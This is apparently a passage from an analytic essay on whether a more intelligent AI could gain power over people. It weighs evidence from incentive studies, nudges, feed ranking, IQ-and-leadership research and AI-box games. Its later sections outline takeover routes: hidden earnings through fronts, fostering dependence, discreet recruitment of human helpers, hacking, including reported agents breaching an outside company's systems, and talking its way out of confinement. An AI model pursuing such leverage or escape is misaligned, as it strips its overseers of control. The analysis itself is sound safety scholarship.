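The law assumes that any single response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance. Ashby also gives a version without this assumption. If each response gives the same outcome for *k* different disturbances, the minimum falls by log<sub>2</sub> *k*. In the extreme case of a fence, emus may arrive at any of eight places along it, but they all end up on the same side, so *k* is 8 and the minimum is 3 − 3 − 0 = 0. One response is therefore enough, and nobody has to predict where the emus will arrive.

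Applying the law to people also means deciding which disturbances to count as different. *What is a Systems Approach?* (2008) calls this the key assumption in real-world uses of the law. A talker can choose among billions of sentences, but if the guard reacts to all of them the same way, they amount to a single response. The law, which Ashby wrote "owes nothing to experiment", therefore cannot settle how much a superintelligence could do by talking, since that depends on what is in the table.

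Limited knowledge restricts control in a similar way. Touchette and Lloyd prove in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* that each bit of information a controller gathers improves its control by at most one bit over the best it could do without information. A prisoner who had eight suitable responses but knew only whether the number of the guard's mood was odd or even would also be left with at least two bits of uncertainty.

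### Payments and messages

COVID-19 vaccination is useful for comparing ways to influence people, because researchers and governments tried several to encourage it. *Monetary incentives increase COVID-19 vaccinations* (Campos-Mercade, Meier and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomized trial with 8,286 Swedes aged 18 to 49, run just as each age group became eligible. One group was offered 200 kronor, about $24, for getting vaccinated within 30 days. Three other groups did short exercises meant to persuade them. One listed four people who would benefit if they got vaccinated, one wrote down arguments that might convince somebody else, and one took a quiz about the vaccines' safety and effectiveness.

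According to national records, 71.6% of the control group got vaccinated in time. The payment raised this by 4.2 percentage points, or about one in seven of the people who would otherwise have waited longer or refused. The three exercises together raised it by 1.2 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero and significantly less than the payment's effect. Writing arguments raised the share of people who said they would get vaccinated by 2.7 points, but there was no detectable matching rise in vaccinations. Reminders made no detectable difference either.

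The trial tried to persuade people with a quiz, which is much less persuasive than the AI models that got people to sign petitions, and nobody in the trial had a conversation. It therefore doesn't show how money compares with the best available persuasion. A trial comparing $24 with a 15-minute chat with a leading model would be useful.

Small payments also seem to do little to persuade people who firmly object. In *Payments and freedoms*, Sprengholz, Henkel and Betsch (2022) asked 782 unvaccinated Germans whether they would get vaccinated for amounts up to €10,000. The share who were willing rose significantly only at €3,250 or more. These were stated intentions, so they may not predict what people would do if they were actually offered the money.

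### Nudges and defaults

A nudge changes how a choice is presented without forbidding any option or significantly changing its cost. Governments have set up teams, called nudge units, to design letters and emails on this principle. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) compared 126 randomized trials by two American units, covering 23 million people, with trials published in academic journals. The average nudge raised the share of people who did the desired thing by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and 1.4 points in the units' trials. They attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, since small studies tend to be published only if they happen to find large effects.

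In an earlier draft, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) also asked people to guess the units' average effect. The median guess was 4 points. People who designed nudges for a living guessed more accurately, with a median of 1.95, but their accuracy did not make the letters work better. Academic expertise did not obviously help either. Trials with direct academic involvement averaged 1.0 points, compared with 1.7 for the unit that worked without academics.

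The units could rarely change a default, which is what happens when a person does nothing. Defaults tend to have larger effects than letters. In autumn 2023, Dutch health authorities invited everyone aged 60 or over to get a COVID-19 vaccination. People born between January 1934 and 1 May 1952 received an appointment, and the rest had to book one. In *The effect of pre-booked appointments on COVID-19 vaccine uptake*, Haverkate, van de Kassteele and colleagues compared people born just before and just after each cut-off, who should be alike in almost every other way. Their data covered 4.0 million previously vaccinated people.

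Two other studies of pre-booked appointments gave very different results. *Vaccination nudges* (Bonander, Ekman and Jakobsson, 2022) studied 16- and 17-year-olds in the Swedish region of Uppsala, and Karlstad University's *“Nudges” lead to more vaccinations* gives the size of the effect. *Pre-Booked Vaccination Appointments as a Nudge* (Moeller, Halla and Thomas, 2026) followed more than 450,000 unvaccinated adults in Austria, where only some states sent letters with appointments in December 2021.

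Some governments went further and limited what unvaccinated people could do. France, Germany and Italy introduced certificates that people needed to enter many public places and later their workplaces. *The effect of COVID certificates on vaccine uptake* estimates how many people would have got vaccinated without the certificates.

| Lever | People | Basis of comparison | Rise in vaccination (pp) |
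|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive exercises | Swedes aged 18–49 | Random assignment | 1.2 (possibly zero) |
| $24 payment | Swedes aged 18–49 | Random assignment | 4.2 |
| Pre-booked appointment | Dutch people aged about 72 and about 90 | Birth-date cut-offs | 3.3 and 4.7 |
| Pre-booked appointment | Uppsala residents aged 16–17 | Neighbouring municipalities | About 10 |
| Pre-booked appointment | Unvaccinated Austrian adults | States without the letters, and differences in timing | 0.8 |
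| Certificates | Populations of France, Germany and Italy | Estimated course without certificates | 13.0, 6.2 and 9.7 |

These figures don't rank the levers precisely, because the studies began with different vaccination rates and ran for different lengths of time. The certificate estimates also depend on a statistical model of what would have happened without certificates. In France, the model implies that certificates led more than a third of the people who would still have been unvaccinated at the end of 2021 to get vaccinated.

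The differences in results among the three appointment studies are more informative. A booked appointment mainly helps people who are willing to go but have not arranged it. By December 2021 Austrians could walk into many vaccination centres without booking, so most of those still unvaccinated had probably decided against it. The letters had much less effect in places where a party founded to oppose COVID-19 vaccination had done well. Recipients could also ignore the appointment without penalty.

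### Changing what a platform shows

The owner of a social media platform controls what information its users see. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested how much this control can affect users. They recruited 9,386 people who installed a browser extension that could rearrange their Facebook, X and Reddit feeds. For up to six months around the 2024 American election, a control group saw its usual feeds and everyone else got one of five alternatives. Two moved compassionate or well-reasoned posts up the feed, and one of these also moved insults and outrage down. A third showed posts that broke party stereotypes, a fourth showed political posts likely to interest both sides, and the fifth added news from reliable sources.

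On average, the five new feeds reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and toward the other narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers found no effect on well-being, empathy for the other side or support for political violence. They also found no effect on knowledge of the news, even among people whose feeds had added news.

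The extension worked only on desktop computers, and people do most of their scrolling on phones, so a platform could probably achieve more. But controlling what people see does not necessarily influence them more than talking to them directly. A review that Stray and colleagues cite found that depolarization exercises, most of them one-off, narrowed the same gap by an average of 5.4 points, though perhaps only briefly.

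Some effects of an algorithmic feed may last after it is switched off. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users to spend seven weeks on either X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on those already using it, probably because it had led them to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing afterwards. Neither change affected which party people supported.

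### When the less intelligent party steers

The rabies virus has only five genes, yet it has some control over a dog. It infects the dog's brain, which often makes the animal aggressive, and it also gets into the saliva, so a bite can pass it on. Its control depends on physical access to the nervous system, as it did for the researchers who put electrodes into rats. This ability evolved by natural selection, because variants that changed their hosts in ways that spread the virus left more copies. Strictly speaking, the virus does not steer the dog, because it chooses nothing. It produces one particular result fairly reliably, but it cannot direct the dog to do anything else.

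A cuckoo chick gets much more elaborate care. The mother cuckoo lays her egg in the nest of a smaller bird, such as a reed warbler. Within a day or so of hatching, the blind chick pushes the other eggs out of the nest. The hosts then feed it for weeks, even once it is several times their size. Its rapid begging call deceives them by sounding like a whole brood of hungry warblers. The chick also has leverage, because the hosts have no other nestlings left to feed. It inherits this behaviour rather than learning it, because natural selection favoured cuckoos whose hosts fed them.

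Employers routinely direct people who are more able than they are. A hospital manager who could never have passed a medical exam can decide which days a surgeon operates. The manager's power comes with the position, which carries control over pay and jobs, much as in the prisoner's dilemma experiment where some students could replace their partners. To exercise that control, the manager relies on employment law that legislators and courts developed and a payroll that accountants run.

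Ashby's law helps to explain why an employer has to do so little. A traffic jam, a broken alarm clock or a sick child might keep the surgeon from arriving at eight, and the manager has no separate response to each. He only has to choose the result and pay the salary, because the surgeon supplies the intelligence needed to deal with the disturbances and arrive on time.

### How people get round leverage

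People resisted governments' COVID-19 certificates in most of the ways they can resist leverage. Some bought forged certificates, others took repeated tests where a negative result was enough for entry, and crowds in France demonstrated against the rules for weeks. Each of these gave people back an option the government had tried to remove, whereas the emus at the fence could do nothing similar.

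Workers have more ways to resist because the employer needs them. They can ask for more money, strike, or work to rule, following every regulation so exactly that the work slows down. An able employee is also harder to replace and can more easily find another job. If a surgeon tells a manager that an operation is too dangerous, the manager may have no way to check. The gap in intelligence, or at least in knowledge, then weakens the less able side's leverage.

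Many people also comply only as far as someone can check. Among participants whose settings Gauthier and colleagues could see, about one in nine was not using the feed they had been paid to use. The Swedish payments avoided this problem because national records showed who had been vaccinated. Paying people to believe that the vaccine was safe would be much harder, since anyone could claim to believe it and take the money.

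Checking on a whole population takes many people. Ashby answered the common claim that Hitler had total control over Germany by saying that, under Ashby's own law, one man's power to regulate a country was "just 1 man-power". Hitler did have more effect than other people, but he could not personally respond to what millions of them did. He depended on officials and police, and he had to steer them too.

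### What intelligence adds to a lever

An attempt to steer people can have the opposite effect if whoever makes it misunderstands them. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that wanted its users to sleep more. Between one and five in the morning, the platform promoted videos of celebrities urging viewers to go to bed. In a randomized experiment, this increased late-night use by 14.75%, and some of the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues think the platform's recommendation software had been showing these users too few celebrity videos, and learned to show them more when they watched the sleep reminders.

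A better model of the users might have prevented this mistake. With a better model of the people they wrote to, the Austrian authorities might also have realized that those with firm objections needed something other than an appointment, and perhaps that the letters were worth sending only to the rest. Timing also matters. The adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues trained got more from the same 25 rewards by choosing when to give them. A platform owner who understood the results from X might concentrate on a user's first weeks, when people decide whom to follow.

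Such insight is more useful the more people's responses differ. The Dutch appointments worked better for some groups than for others, so an official who knew which groups would respond could have used the appointments more efficiently. In Sweden, the $24 payment had a similar effect across all the social groups that Campos-Mercade and colleagues compared, so knowing a person's income or education would have helped little in deciding whom to pay.

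## Do more intelligent people gain more power over others?

The cleverest people in a country usually don't run it, as they probably would if intelligence alone brought control over others. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts argues that power depends on much else. She considers catastrophe from AI a reasonable concern, but doubts that an advantage in intelligence will eventually outweigh disadvantages in money, allies, social standing and evident trustworthiness. If Charlotte is more intelligent than David, but David has more of all these, Grace knows of no reason to expect Charlotte to end up with more control.

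She also argues that humans owe their success mostly to shared knowledge. In her example, a Stone Age genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from other continents. The American relies on discoveries that others made and passed on, and on banks and the internet, which help strangers work together. Similarly, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them.

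Alice and Bob show that shared knowledge makes people rich, but Bob's drinks give him no power over anyone. A better test of whether intelligence brings power would compare Alice with the rest of her band, who had the same tools and much the same knowledge. Studies of people living in one country today come close to this comparison.

### Grace's evidence and her impressions

Some of Grace's examples are true but prove little. Elephants do not rule gnats, as she says, but they would gain nothing from doing so. Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world, but it doesn't try to be one.

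Her other points are impressions, and she presents several of them as such. The biggest differences in power don't seem to her to be due to intelligence, and clever people's private lives don't seem much more successful than anyone else's. She also thinks that people who display their intelligence, such as writers and comedians, become rich and famous more often than engineers, who use theirs to make decisions, but she concedes that this may only reflect which fields give most of the rewards to a few stars.

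Two of her examples are based on measurements. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and elected representatives are somewhat more intelligent than the people they represent. Much larger studies, some from before she wrote and some from after, examine leadership, political office and income in more detail than she does.

### What a correlation of 0.3 means

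Judge, Colbert and Ilies (2004), in *Intelligence and leadership*, combined 151 samples from earlier research. The correlation between intelligence and leadership was 0.21, or 0.27 after they corrected for the narrow range of intelligence in many samples. It was higher when other people rated a person's intelligence than when a written test measured it. Appearing intelligent may therefore help a leader more than scoring well on a test, though people may also rate someone as more intelligent because that person is a leader.

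A correlation of 0.3, slightly above the higher figure, means that differences in intelligence account for 9% (0.3²) of the variation in leadership. If intelligence and leadership both follow a bell curve, the more intelligent of two people picked at random will also be the better leader about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The same correlation matters more at the extremes. Someone with an IQ of 130 would have about a 3.5% chance of being among the top 1% of leaders, roughly five times the 0.7% chance of someone with an IQ of 100. Nearly all people with an IQ of 130 would still fall outside that top 1%.

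### Leaders who are too clever for their group

Intelligence might also help a leader only up to a point. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed this in *Intelligence and Personal Influence in Groups* (1985). He assumed that people can follow a leader who is cleverer than they are by up to about one standard deviation, or 15 to 16 IQ points. Anyone further below cannot understand what the leader proposes, and anyone cleverer than the leader may criticise it. Let *g* be the leader's advantage over the group's average, in standard deviations, and Φ(*g*) the share of the group who are less intelligent than the leader. Then:

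influence = [Φ(*g*) − Φ(*g* − 1)] − [1 − Φ(*g*)]

The first bracket is the share of people who are less intelligent but can follow, and the second is the share of potential critics. Influence is greatest when *g* is ½ + ln 2, or about 1.2.

| Leader's advantage (standard deviations) | Can follow the leader | Cleverer than the leader | Difference (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.1% | 50.0% | −15.9 |
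| 0.5 | 38.3% | 30.9% | 7.4 |
| 1.2 | 30.6% | 11.5% | 19.1 |
| 2 | 13.6% | 2.3% | 11.3 |
| 3 | 2.1% | 0.1% | 2.0 |

Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017), in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, tested the prediction that ratings of managers' leadership would peak at an IQ of about 124. They studied 379 middle managers, mostly in Europe, and had intelligence scores and complete data for 171. On average, nearly eight subordinates, colleagues and bosses rated how each manager led. The ratings peaked at an IQ of about 120. Around 106, higher scores went with much better ratings, but around 128 they went with worse ones.

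The drop in ratings among the highest-scoring managers is based on few people, since the spread of scores suggests that only about ten of the 171 managers scored above 128. The ratings also measure how managers came across, and Antonakis and colleagues stress that a very intelligent manager may get better results than the ratings suggest. Among American presidents, estimated intelligence correlates at 0.55 with historians' ratings of their performance, even though the brightest presidents won their elections by the narrowest margins.

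Taken literally, Simonton's model implies that a mind ten standard deviations above its audience would have no influence, because nobody would understand it. This result depends on the model's assumption that leaders don't simplify what they say, since doing so might seem condescending to some listeners and unsophisticated to others. If people accepted a simplified message, more intelligence would always help, though each increase would help less than the last. An AI can also talk to each person privately and at that person's level, while a manager has to address the whole office at once. People clearly understood the AI models that beat champion debaters.

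### Chief executives, politicians and top earners

For decades Sweden tested nearly all its young men for military service, usually at 18, before most of them had started a career. *Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) matched the scores of 1.3 million men with their later jobs, including about 26,000 who became chief executives. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) used the same tests to study elected politicians, and *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) used them to study the wages of 59,000 men. *IQ matters more at the very top* (Cowen, 2024) describes similar work by Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Marko Terviö on more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway.

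| Group | Score on the cognitive test |
|---|---|
| Swedish mayors | 0.68 standard deviations above the average man |
| Swedish members of parliament | 0.84 above the average man |
| Chief executives of small Swedish companies | About 0.5 above the average man |
| Chief executives of large Swedish companies | Median higher than 83% of men |
| Swedish men earning over €60,000 a year | About 1 above the average man |
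| Top 1% of earners in Finland and Norway | About 1 above the median earner |

In Sweden, the average member of parliament outscored about four men in five. Grace's description of elected representatives' scores as a slightly shifted curve understates this difference. The gap between elected politicians and their siblings was 70% as large as the gap between politicians and the population, so family background explains only a small part of the difference.

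But the people with the highest intelligence scores were not the ones in charge. Of the professions that Dal Bó and colleagues compared, doctors scored highest, followed by academic economists and political scientists. These academics had some of the lowest scores for leadership, which military psychologists had assessed in an interview.

The table shows how intelligent powerful people are, but not how much power intelligent people tend to have. Adams and colleagues examined both. They combined intelligence, height and psychologists' assessments of personality into one score, weighted by how well each predicted who became a chief executive. Personality received 58% of the weight, intelligence 31% and height 12%, so an extra centimetre of height was worth about 0.9 IQ points. The median chief executive of a large company scored higher than 95% of men. But about 18,000 men working in management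 scored higher than that median, and they outnumbered the chief executives of large companies by more than 100 to one. These men had all chosen management, so lack of interest can't fully explain why so few of them ran large companies.

Those chief executives earned about 12 times as much as men outside the elite professions. After the researchers adjusted for all three traits, the executives still earned 9.7 times as much. Luck, contacts, experience and abilities that the army did not test may explain some of the remaining gap.

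Studies of income found different patterns among the highest earners. In Sweden, average intelligence stopped rising with income above €60,000 a year, and the top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. In Finland and Norway, average intelligence rose fastest at the top. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023), an early note on the Finnish data, calls the reason for the difference a mystery. Even in Finland, men with similar scores had very different incomes. A man who scored higher than three quarters of the men at the 10th percentile of earnings would have scored only slightly above the median for men at the 80th.

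Income and office are also imperfect measures of power over others. A rich surgeon may direct only a small team. A chief executive's power, like the hospital manager's, comes with the position, even if intelligence helped the executive get it.

### Whether people differ too little to tell

Defenders of the claim can object that all these studies compare people, who differ in intelligence by a few standard deviations at most, while a superintelligence might be much further above everyone. Similarly, height makes little difference among professional basketball players, who are all tall, but a player six metres tall would have a great advantage.

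The arithmetic supports this objection. Suppose that each standard deviation of intelligence adds 0.3 standard deviations of leadership, and that everything else contributes a variance of 0.91. If *s* is the spread of intelligence in a population, with 1 as the normal human spread, then:

correlation² = (0.3*s*)² / [(0.3*s*)² + 0.91]

The correlation is 0.3 when *s* is 1 and 0.95 when *s* is 10, at which point intelligence would decide nearly everything. A weak correlation among people is therefore compatible with a much more intelligent mind having a huge advantage.

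However, this assumes that each further step in intelligence adds as much as the last. The managers' ratings suggest that each step may add less or even become a handicap, at least in how people perceive a leader. Further steps might also add more, for instance if a mind could invent things that no human can. Data on humans cannot settle which is true for levels of intelligence that no human has reached, such as an IQ of 250.

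Grace replies that people differ more than the objection assumes, and uses chess as her example. Elo ratings measure a player's strength from results against other players. The best and worst human players are about 2,000 points apart, while the distance from random moves up to amateur play is perhaps 400 to 2,800 points. By that measure, the human range is large compared with everything below it. Computers took about four decades to cross much of the human range, reaching amateur level in the 1950s and world champion level in 1997.

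Her reply rebuts the claim that all people perform at nearly the same level, but it is a weaker answer to the objection itself. As she says, the estimate for random play comes from guesses on a chess website. Chess skill also depends heavily on practice. Two equally intelligent people can be far apart if one has studied the game for 20 years and the other learned the rules last week, so the range of chess ratings doesn't measure how much people differ in the ability to learn, predict and plan. The range also shows how far people are above random play, while the objection is about how far a machine could be above people.

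Chess may even support the other side of the argument. Under the Elo formula, a player 2,000 points weaker than the opponent can expect to score about one point in 100,000 games. A large enough gap in skill is decisive in chess because both players start with equal pieces and only skill counts. In most struggles for power, one side starts with more resources. Grace also points out that some tasks leave little room for improvement. For example, even a perfect player can't beat a competent one at noughts and crosses. She thinks there is probably a lot of room above human ability in general, but nobody has measured how much room there is in gaining power.

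### Humans and other apes

The intelligence gap between humans and the other great apes is much wider than any gap among healthy adults, and humans have power over the other apes. Bostrom points out that the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas. If a modest difference in brains gave us that power, a similar step from humans to machines might give machines power over us.

Grace answers that humans without their culture are much like other animals. History partly supports her. People with brains about as large as ours have existed for well over 100,000 years, and for most of that time they were few and had little effect on where gorillas lived. Individual brains have changed so little that almost all the growth in human power must have come from accumulated knowledge, better tools and larger numbers. Educated people can also fail without the right culture. In 1861 the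 explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people had long known how to live. A third man, John King, survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

But an ape that can't absorb culture gains little from it. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee called Gua alongside their baby son. She learned some things faster than he did, but she never learned to talk, and the Kelloggs ended the experiment after nine months.

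In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children did no better than the chimpanzees at tasks about space, quantities and cause and effect, but about twice as well at social tasks, such as copying a solution that someone had shown them. Adult humans and chimpanzees would differ far more on the non-social tasks, but by then the humans would have had years of teaching.

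Learning from others is still learning, so this advantage counts as intelligence under the definition used here. It would have achieved little for one person alone, but it became powerful because millions of people could learn from each other over thousands of generations. Intelligence and culture depend on each other, so dividing the credit between them by percentage would not mean much. A human-level AI would not have to start where Alice did, because it could read much of what people have written. Grace guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing this knowledge and at working together.

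As with the emus, people mostly decide where apes can live and whether they survive, but getting a wild chimpanzee to do something in particular is harder. In the 1960s, Jane Goodall used bananas to attract chimpanzees to her camp at Gombe in Tanzania, but they also fought more, and her team had to cut back the feeding.

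## Whether a superior mind could acquire leverage it lacks

A defender of the takeover claim can accept most of the sceptics' case, including Grace's point that power depends on money, allies and trust, and still reply that a superior mind could acquire those things. It would have to rely on words at first, but only until it had something better to offer, as Jane Goodall did when she used bananas to draw the chimpanzees at Gombe to her camp.

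Most of the evidence on persuasion doesn't address the argument that a more intelligent system could acquire leverage it lacks. A prisoner who can't persuade a guard may still earn money in the prison workshop and bribe him. Much depends on how the system would first gain leverage and who could stop it.

### Earning money and becoming useful

The most ordinary way for a superior mind to start gaining leverage is to sell its work. People already pay for software and text that AI writes, but the money goes to the companies that run the models. To keep its earnings, a system would need a bank account, and banks check who is opening one. It might get around this by using cryptocurrency or a human front. It would still make little profit if many systems of similar ability sold the same work, because competition would push the price down towards the cost of the computing power. A system far more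 intelligent than its rivals could charge much more for as long as it kept that lead.

Spending the money takes less intelligence than earning it, and money can work where argument fails. In June 2025 a writer for Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, promised to try very hard to settle one bet as "no" and invited users to argue for "yes". Arguments, threats of bad ratings and offers of cat pictures had little effect. The writer gave in at the end of the month, after users had pledged about $4,000 to charity and one persistent user had turned up in person. The concession was trivial, and people would want far more to betray an employer, if they would do it at all.

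Good advice can also create leverage, because people come to depend on it. A company that lets an AI run its accounts, hiring and software for two years may have no one left who can do these jobs. Its managers might then accept decisions they dislike because losing the system would be worse. If an AI ran a company or a government much better than people could, it might gain a great deal of power this way without being especially persuasive.

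Making managers dependent takes a long record of being right, and they can protect themselves by using rival systems and keeping some staff who still know the work. Dependence also gives control only over requests the managers would rather grant than lose the help. If an accountant threatens to resign unless the boss commits a crime, the boss will usually refuse and lose the accountant. The threat also reveals what the accountant wants, which gives the boss a reason to find a replacement. Quietly biased advice doesn't reveal this, but like the estate agents' advice, it has to stay within the range that looks reasonable.

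### Recruiting a few helpers

An AI without money could look for people willing to help it for free. Some users campaigned for GPT-4o's return without being prompted by the model, and a system that talks to hundreds of millions of people will reach some who are lonely, ambitious or already keen for AI to be in charge. Those willing to help would identify themselves by responding, as people do when they answer a scammer's email.

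Suppose that each approach succeeds with probability *p*, and that each failure has a probability *q* of exposing the whole plan. The chance of gaining a helper before exposure is then:

*p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*]

To get ten helpers, the system has to do this ten times in a row. The invented rates below show how the two probabilities combine.

| Approaches that succeed (*p*) | Failures that expose the plan (*q*) | Chance of one helper | Chance of ten helpers |
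|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | Almost none |
| 1% | 1% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 91% | 39% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 99% | 91% |

If failure carried no risk, a persuader who succeeded once in a thousand attempts could approach 5,000 people and have a 99% chance of recruiting at least one helper. With a 1% risk of exposure from each failure, the chance never exceeds about 9%, however many people they approach. Being discreet therefore matters about as much as being persuasive. Greater intelligence could help with both, by identifying people who are likely to agree and unlikely to tell anyone.

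The formula generously assumes that helpers stay loyal and keep quiet. They also have to be useful, and ten devoted fans in ten different towns may not include anyone who works in the right building.

### Breaking into computer systems

A superior mind could gain leverage by breaking into computer systems, which doesn't require persuading a person who might become suspicious or call a colleague. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 on OpenAI agents that had gained access to an outside company's systems by technical means. Hacking probably depends more directly on intelligence than any other way of gaining leverage, since finding a flaw in a program is largely a matter of learning, prediction and planning.

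The intruder still needs some connection to the target system and enough time to act before anyone notices. Owners can keep important computers off the network, require two people to approve a dangerous action, and watch for odd behaviour. Switching machines off can also stop the intruder, provided it has not already copied itself elsewhere.

Access to a computer makes it easier to control people, though it doesn't give control by itself. An intruder can pay people with stolen money or threaten them with any secrets found in stolen emails. An engineer may also agree to a request from his manager's account that he would refuse from a stranger.

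### Levers the target cannot imagine

A superior mind might find a method that nobody has anticipated. In *AGI Analogies* (2018), two cats agree to sit still whatever happens, and a person easily breaks the agreement by moving the dot of a laser pointer across the carpet. The cats don't recognise this as an attack, and no cat would have thought of it. An AI as far above people as people are above cats might find a similar trick that works on humans, perhaps a long sequence of vowels that makes the listener let it out.

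Nobody can rule this out by failing to think of an example, because if the argument is right, we would fail to think of one. But a laser pointer gives less control than the story suggests. It gets cats to chase a small moving thing, which they already do by instinct. This is closer to the Brelands' dancing chicken than to the coins in the piggy bank. The person also has to be in the room with a laser, and people learned that the trick works by watching cats. An AI would probably need to try things out on people too, though one with hundreds of millions of users would have plenty of opportunity.

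*AGI Analogies* adds that cows got humans to feed, house and protect them by being delicious, which no human in need of a protector would have thought of. The example is better as a warning that influence can have unexpected causes than as a case of one mind steering another, because the cows did not choose the arrangement and would probably want to leave if they understood it.

A scale of superpersuasion published online in 2026 helps distinguish this kind of power from more familiar ones. It has five levels, and the fourth has two versions.

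| Level | What the AI could get people to do |
|---|---|
| 1. Subhuman | Less than a friend or a reasonably good salesman could |
| 2. Ordinary human | About as much as the best salesman at a local car dealership could |
| 3. Charismatic leader | Devote their lives to a cause they would not otherwise have chosen |
| 4a. Charismatic leader at scale | The same, with a personal approach to each of a very large number of people |
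| 4b. Truly hypnotic | Some things they would never normally do, by means that seem incomprehensible |
| 5. Complete control | Anything their bodies can do, such as swinging an axe after hearing a certain noise |

Leading models can already change opinions more than champion debaters, at least in paid text chats, but no experiment has tested whether they could get people to devote their lives to something. The scale's creator would be surprised if anything above 4a were possible, because an AI that communicates only by text or sound has limited inputs and outputs. What a person types reveals little about the state of their brain. Similarly, two computers can show the same picture while one runs Linux and the other Windows, and an attack that works on one will generally fail on the other. Small errors in predicting a brain may also soon grow into large ones, as they do in weather forecasts.

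Some machines can be manipulated with a carefully chosen input, much as a cat can with a laser pointer. Researchers can alter an image so slightly that people see no difference, yet an AI system mistakes it for something else. They usually find such images by using the system's internal numbers or by testing it many times. Nobody can read a brain's connections through a chat window. Experimenters have triggered seizures in rats by activating particular neurons with light, but they first had to make the neurons sensitive to light and expose the brain.

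The economist Bryan Caplan is confident that not even the greatest intelligence in the universe could find ten words that would make him kill himself. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10<sup>40</sup> strings of ten words, so the AI's difficulty would be finding one that works, if one exists. Caplan is probably right, but he has chosen a test with a tiny message, an extreme act and a target who has been thinking about it in advance. In 1978 more than 900 followers of the preacher Jim Jones died at Jonestown in Guyana, many of them by drinking poison on his instructions. Ten words from a stranger would not have made them do it, but Jones had years to influence them, and he had isolated them in the jungle and posted armed guards.

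Defenders of the claim can concede Caplan's point, because an AI would not need to control him. Lenin and Hitler won enough power to direct whole countries with no more ability than a charismatic leader has. An AI only slightly better than such people could back many candidates at once and drop those who made no progress. Sceptics answer that such influence depends heavily on circumstances. Lenin failed for years before a war created an opportunity for him, and Rasputin's hold over the Russian royal family depended largely on the parents' belief that he could heal their son. An AI could also wait for a crisis, perhaps more patiently, but it would be competing with every other ambitious person and system waiting for the same one.

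### The AI-box games

In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to answer people who thought they could safely confine a dangerous AI and talk to it only by text. He played the AI in two games, each with a volunteer as the gatekeeper, who could let it out. Both gatekeepers, Nathan Russell and then David McFadzean, let him out. If he had failed, he would have owed Russell $10 and McFadzean $20. The only rules they had agreed on were that the conversation would last at least two hours and stay secret.

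Yudkowsky then wrote a protocol for future games. The AI player may not offer real payments or other inducements from outside the game. The gatekeeper can resist by any means, including flat refusal, but must keep talking until the minimum time is up. Yudkowsky later said that he played three more games for much higher stakes, won one, lost two and then stopped.

Yudkowsky has never released the conversations from his AI-box experiments. In a mailing list reply, *Re: AI-Box Experiments* (2002), he explains that people would read the transcript and decide that the argument would not have convinced them. He may well be right about readers, but the secrecy prevents anyone from checking whether the argument would work on a guard who was holding a real AI and could lose their job.

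Other people have played since. The pseudonymous player Tuxedage reports two games, one as gatekeeper and one as the AI, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, and proposes changes to Yudkowsky's rules. Players choose whether to take part and whether to report the result, so nobody knows how often the AI wins.

These games are weak evidence for either side. A gatekeeper who gives in loses only a game and perhaps some pride, and knows throughout that a man is playing the AI. The two-hour rule also guarantees him the gatekeeper's attention, which a real AI might have to earn. But the AI player is only human, so his defeats reveal little about what a superintelligence could do. His wins do refute the claim that no gatekeeper would ever give in to text alone.

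Real prisons offer a larger sample of attempts to talk one's way out. In *Re: The AI Box Experiment*, a post on a role-playing forum, Arenamontanus relays a colleague's point that many prisoners presumably argue for their release and very few get out that way. A jail has rules, checks and penalties for disloyal guards, and getting past such a system can be much harder than convincing one person. An AI's owners could quite easily do the same by ensuring that no single person can let it out.

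### Chess with missing pieces

In the chess version of the argument about limited outputs, a far superhuman program that can use only half its pieces loses to a mediocre human. People can now test this against Leela Chess Zero, a free program with special versions that start the game with pieces missing.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes one such test, in which club players had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move, and could win prize money. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) gives the results of a $300 challenge to strong players on the website Lichess. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, by Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the project, reports on Leela's three matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess.

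| Leela's handicap | Type of game | Opponent | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Fast | Nakamura | Won 14–2 |
| Rook | Fast | Nakamura | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | Fast | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Rook | Slow | Jerusalem players with an average rating of 2166 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
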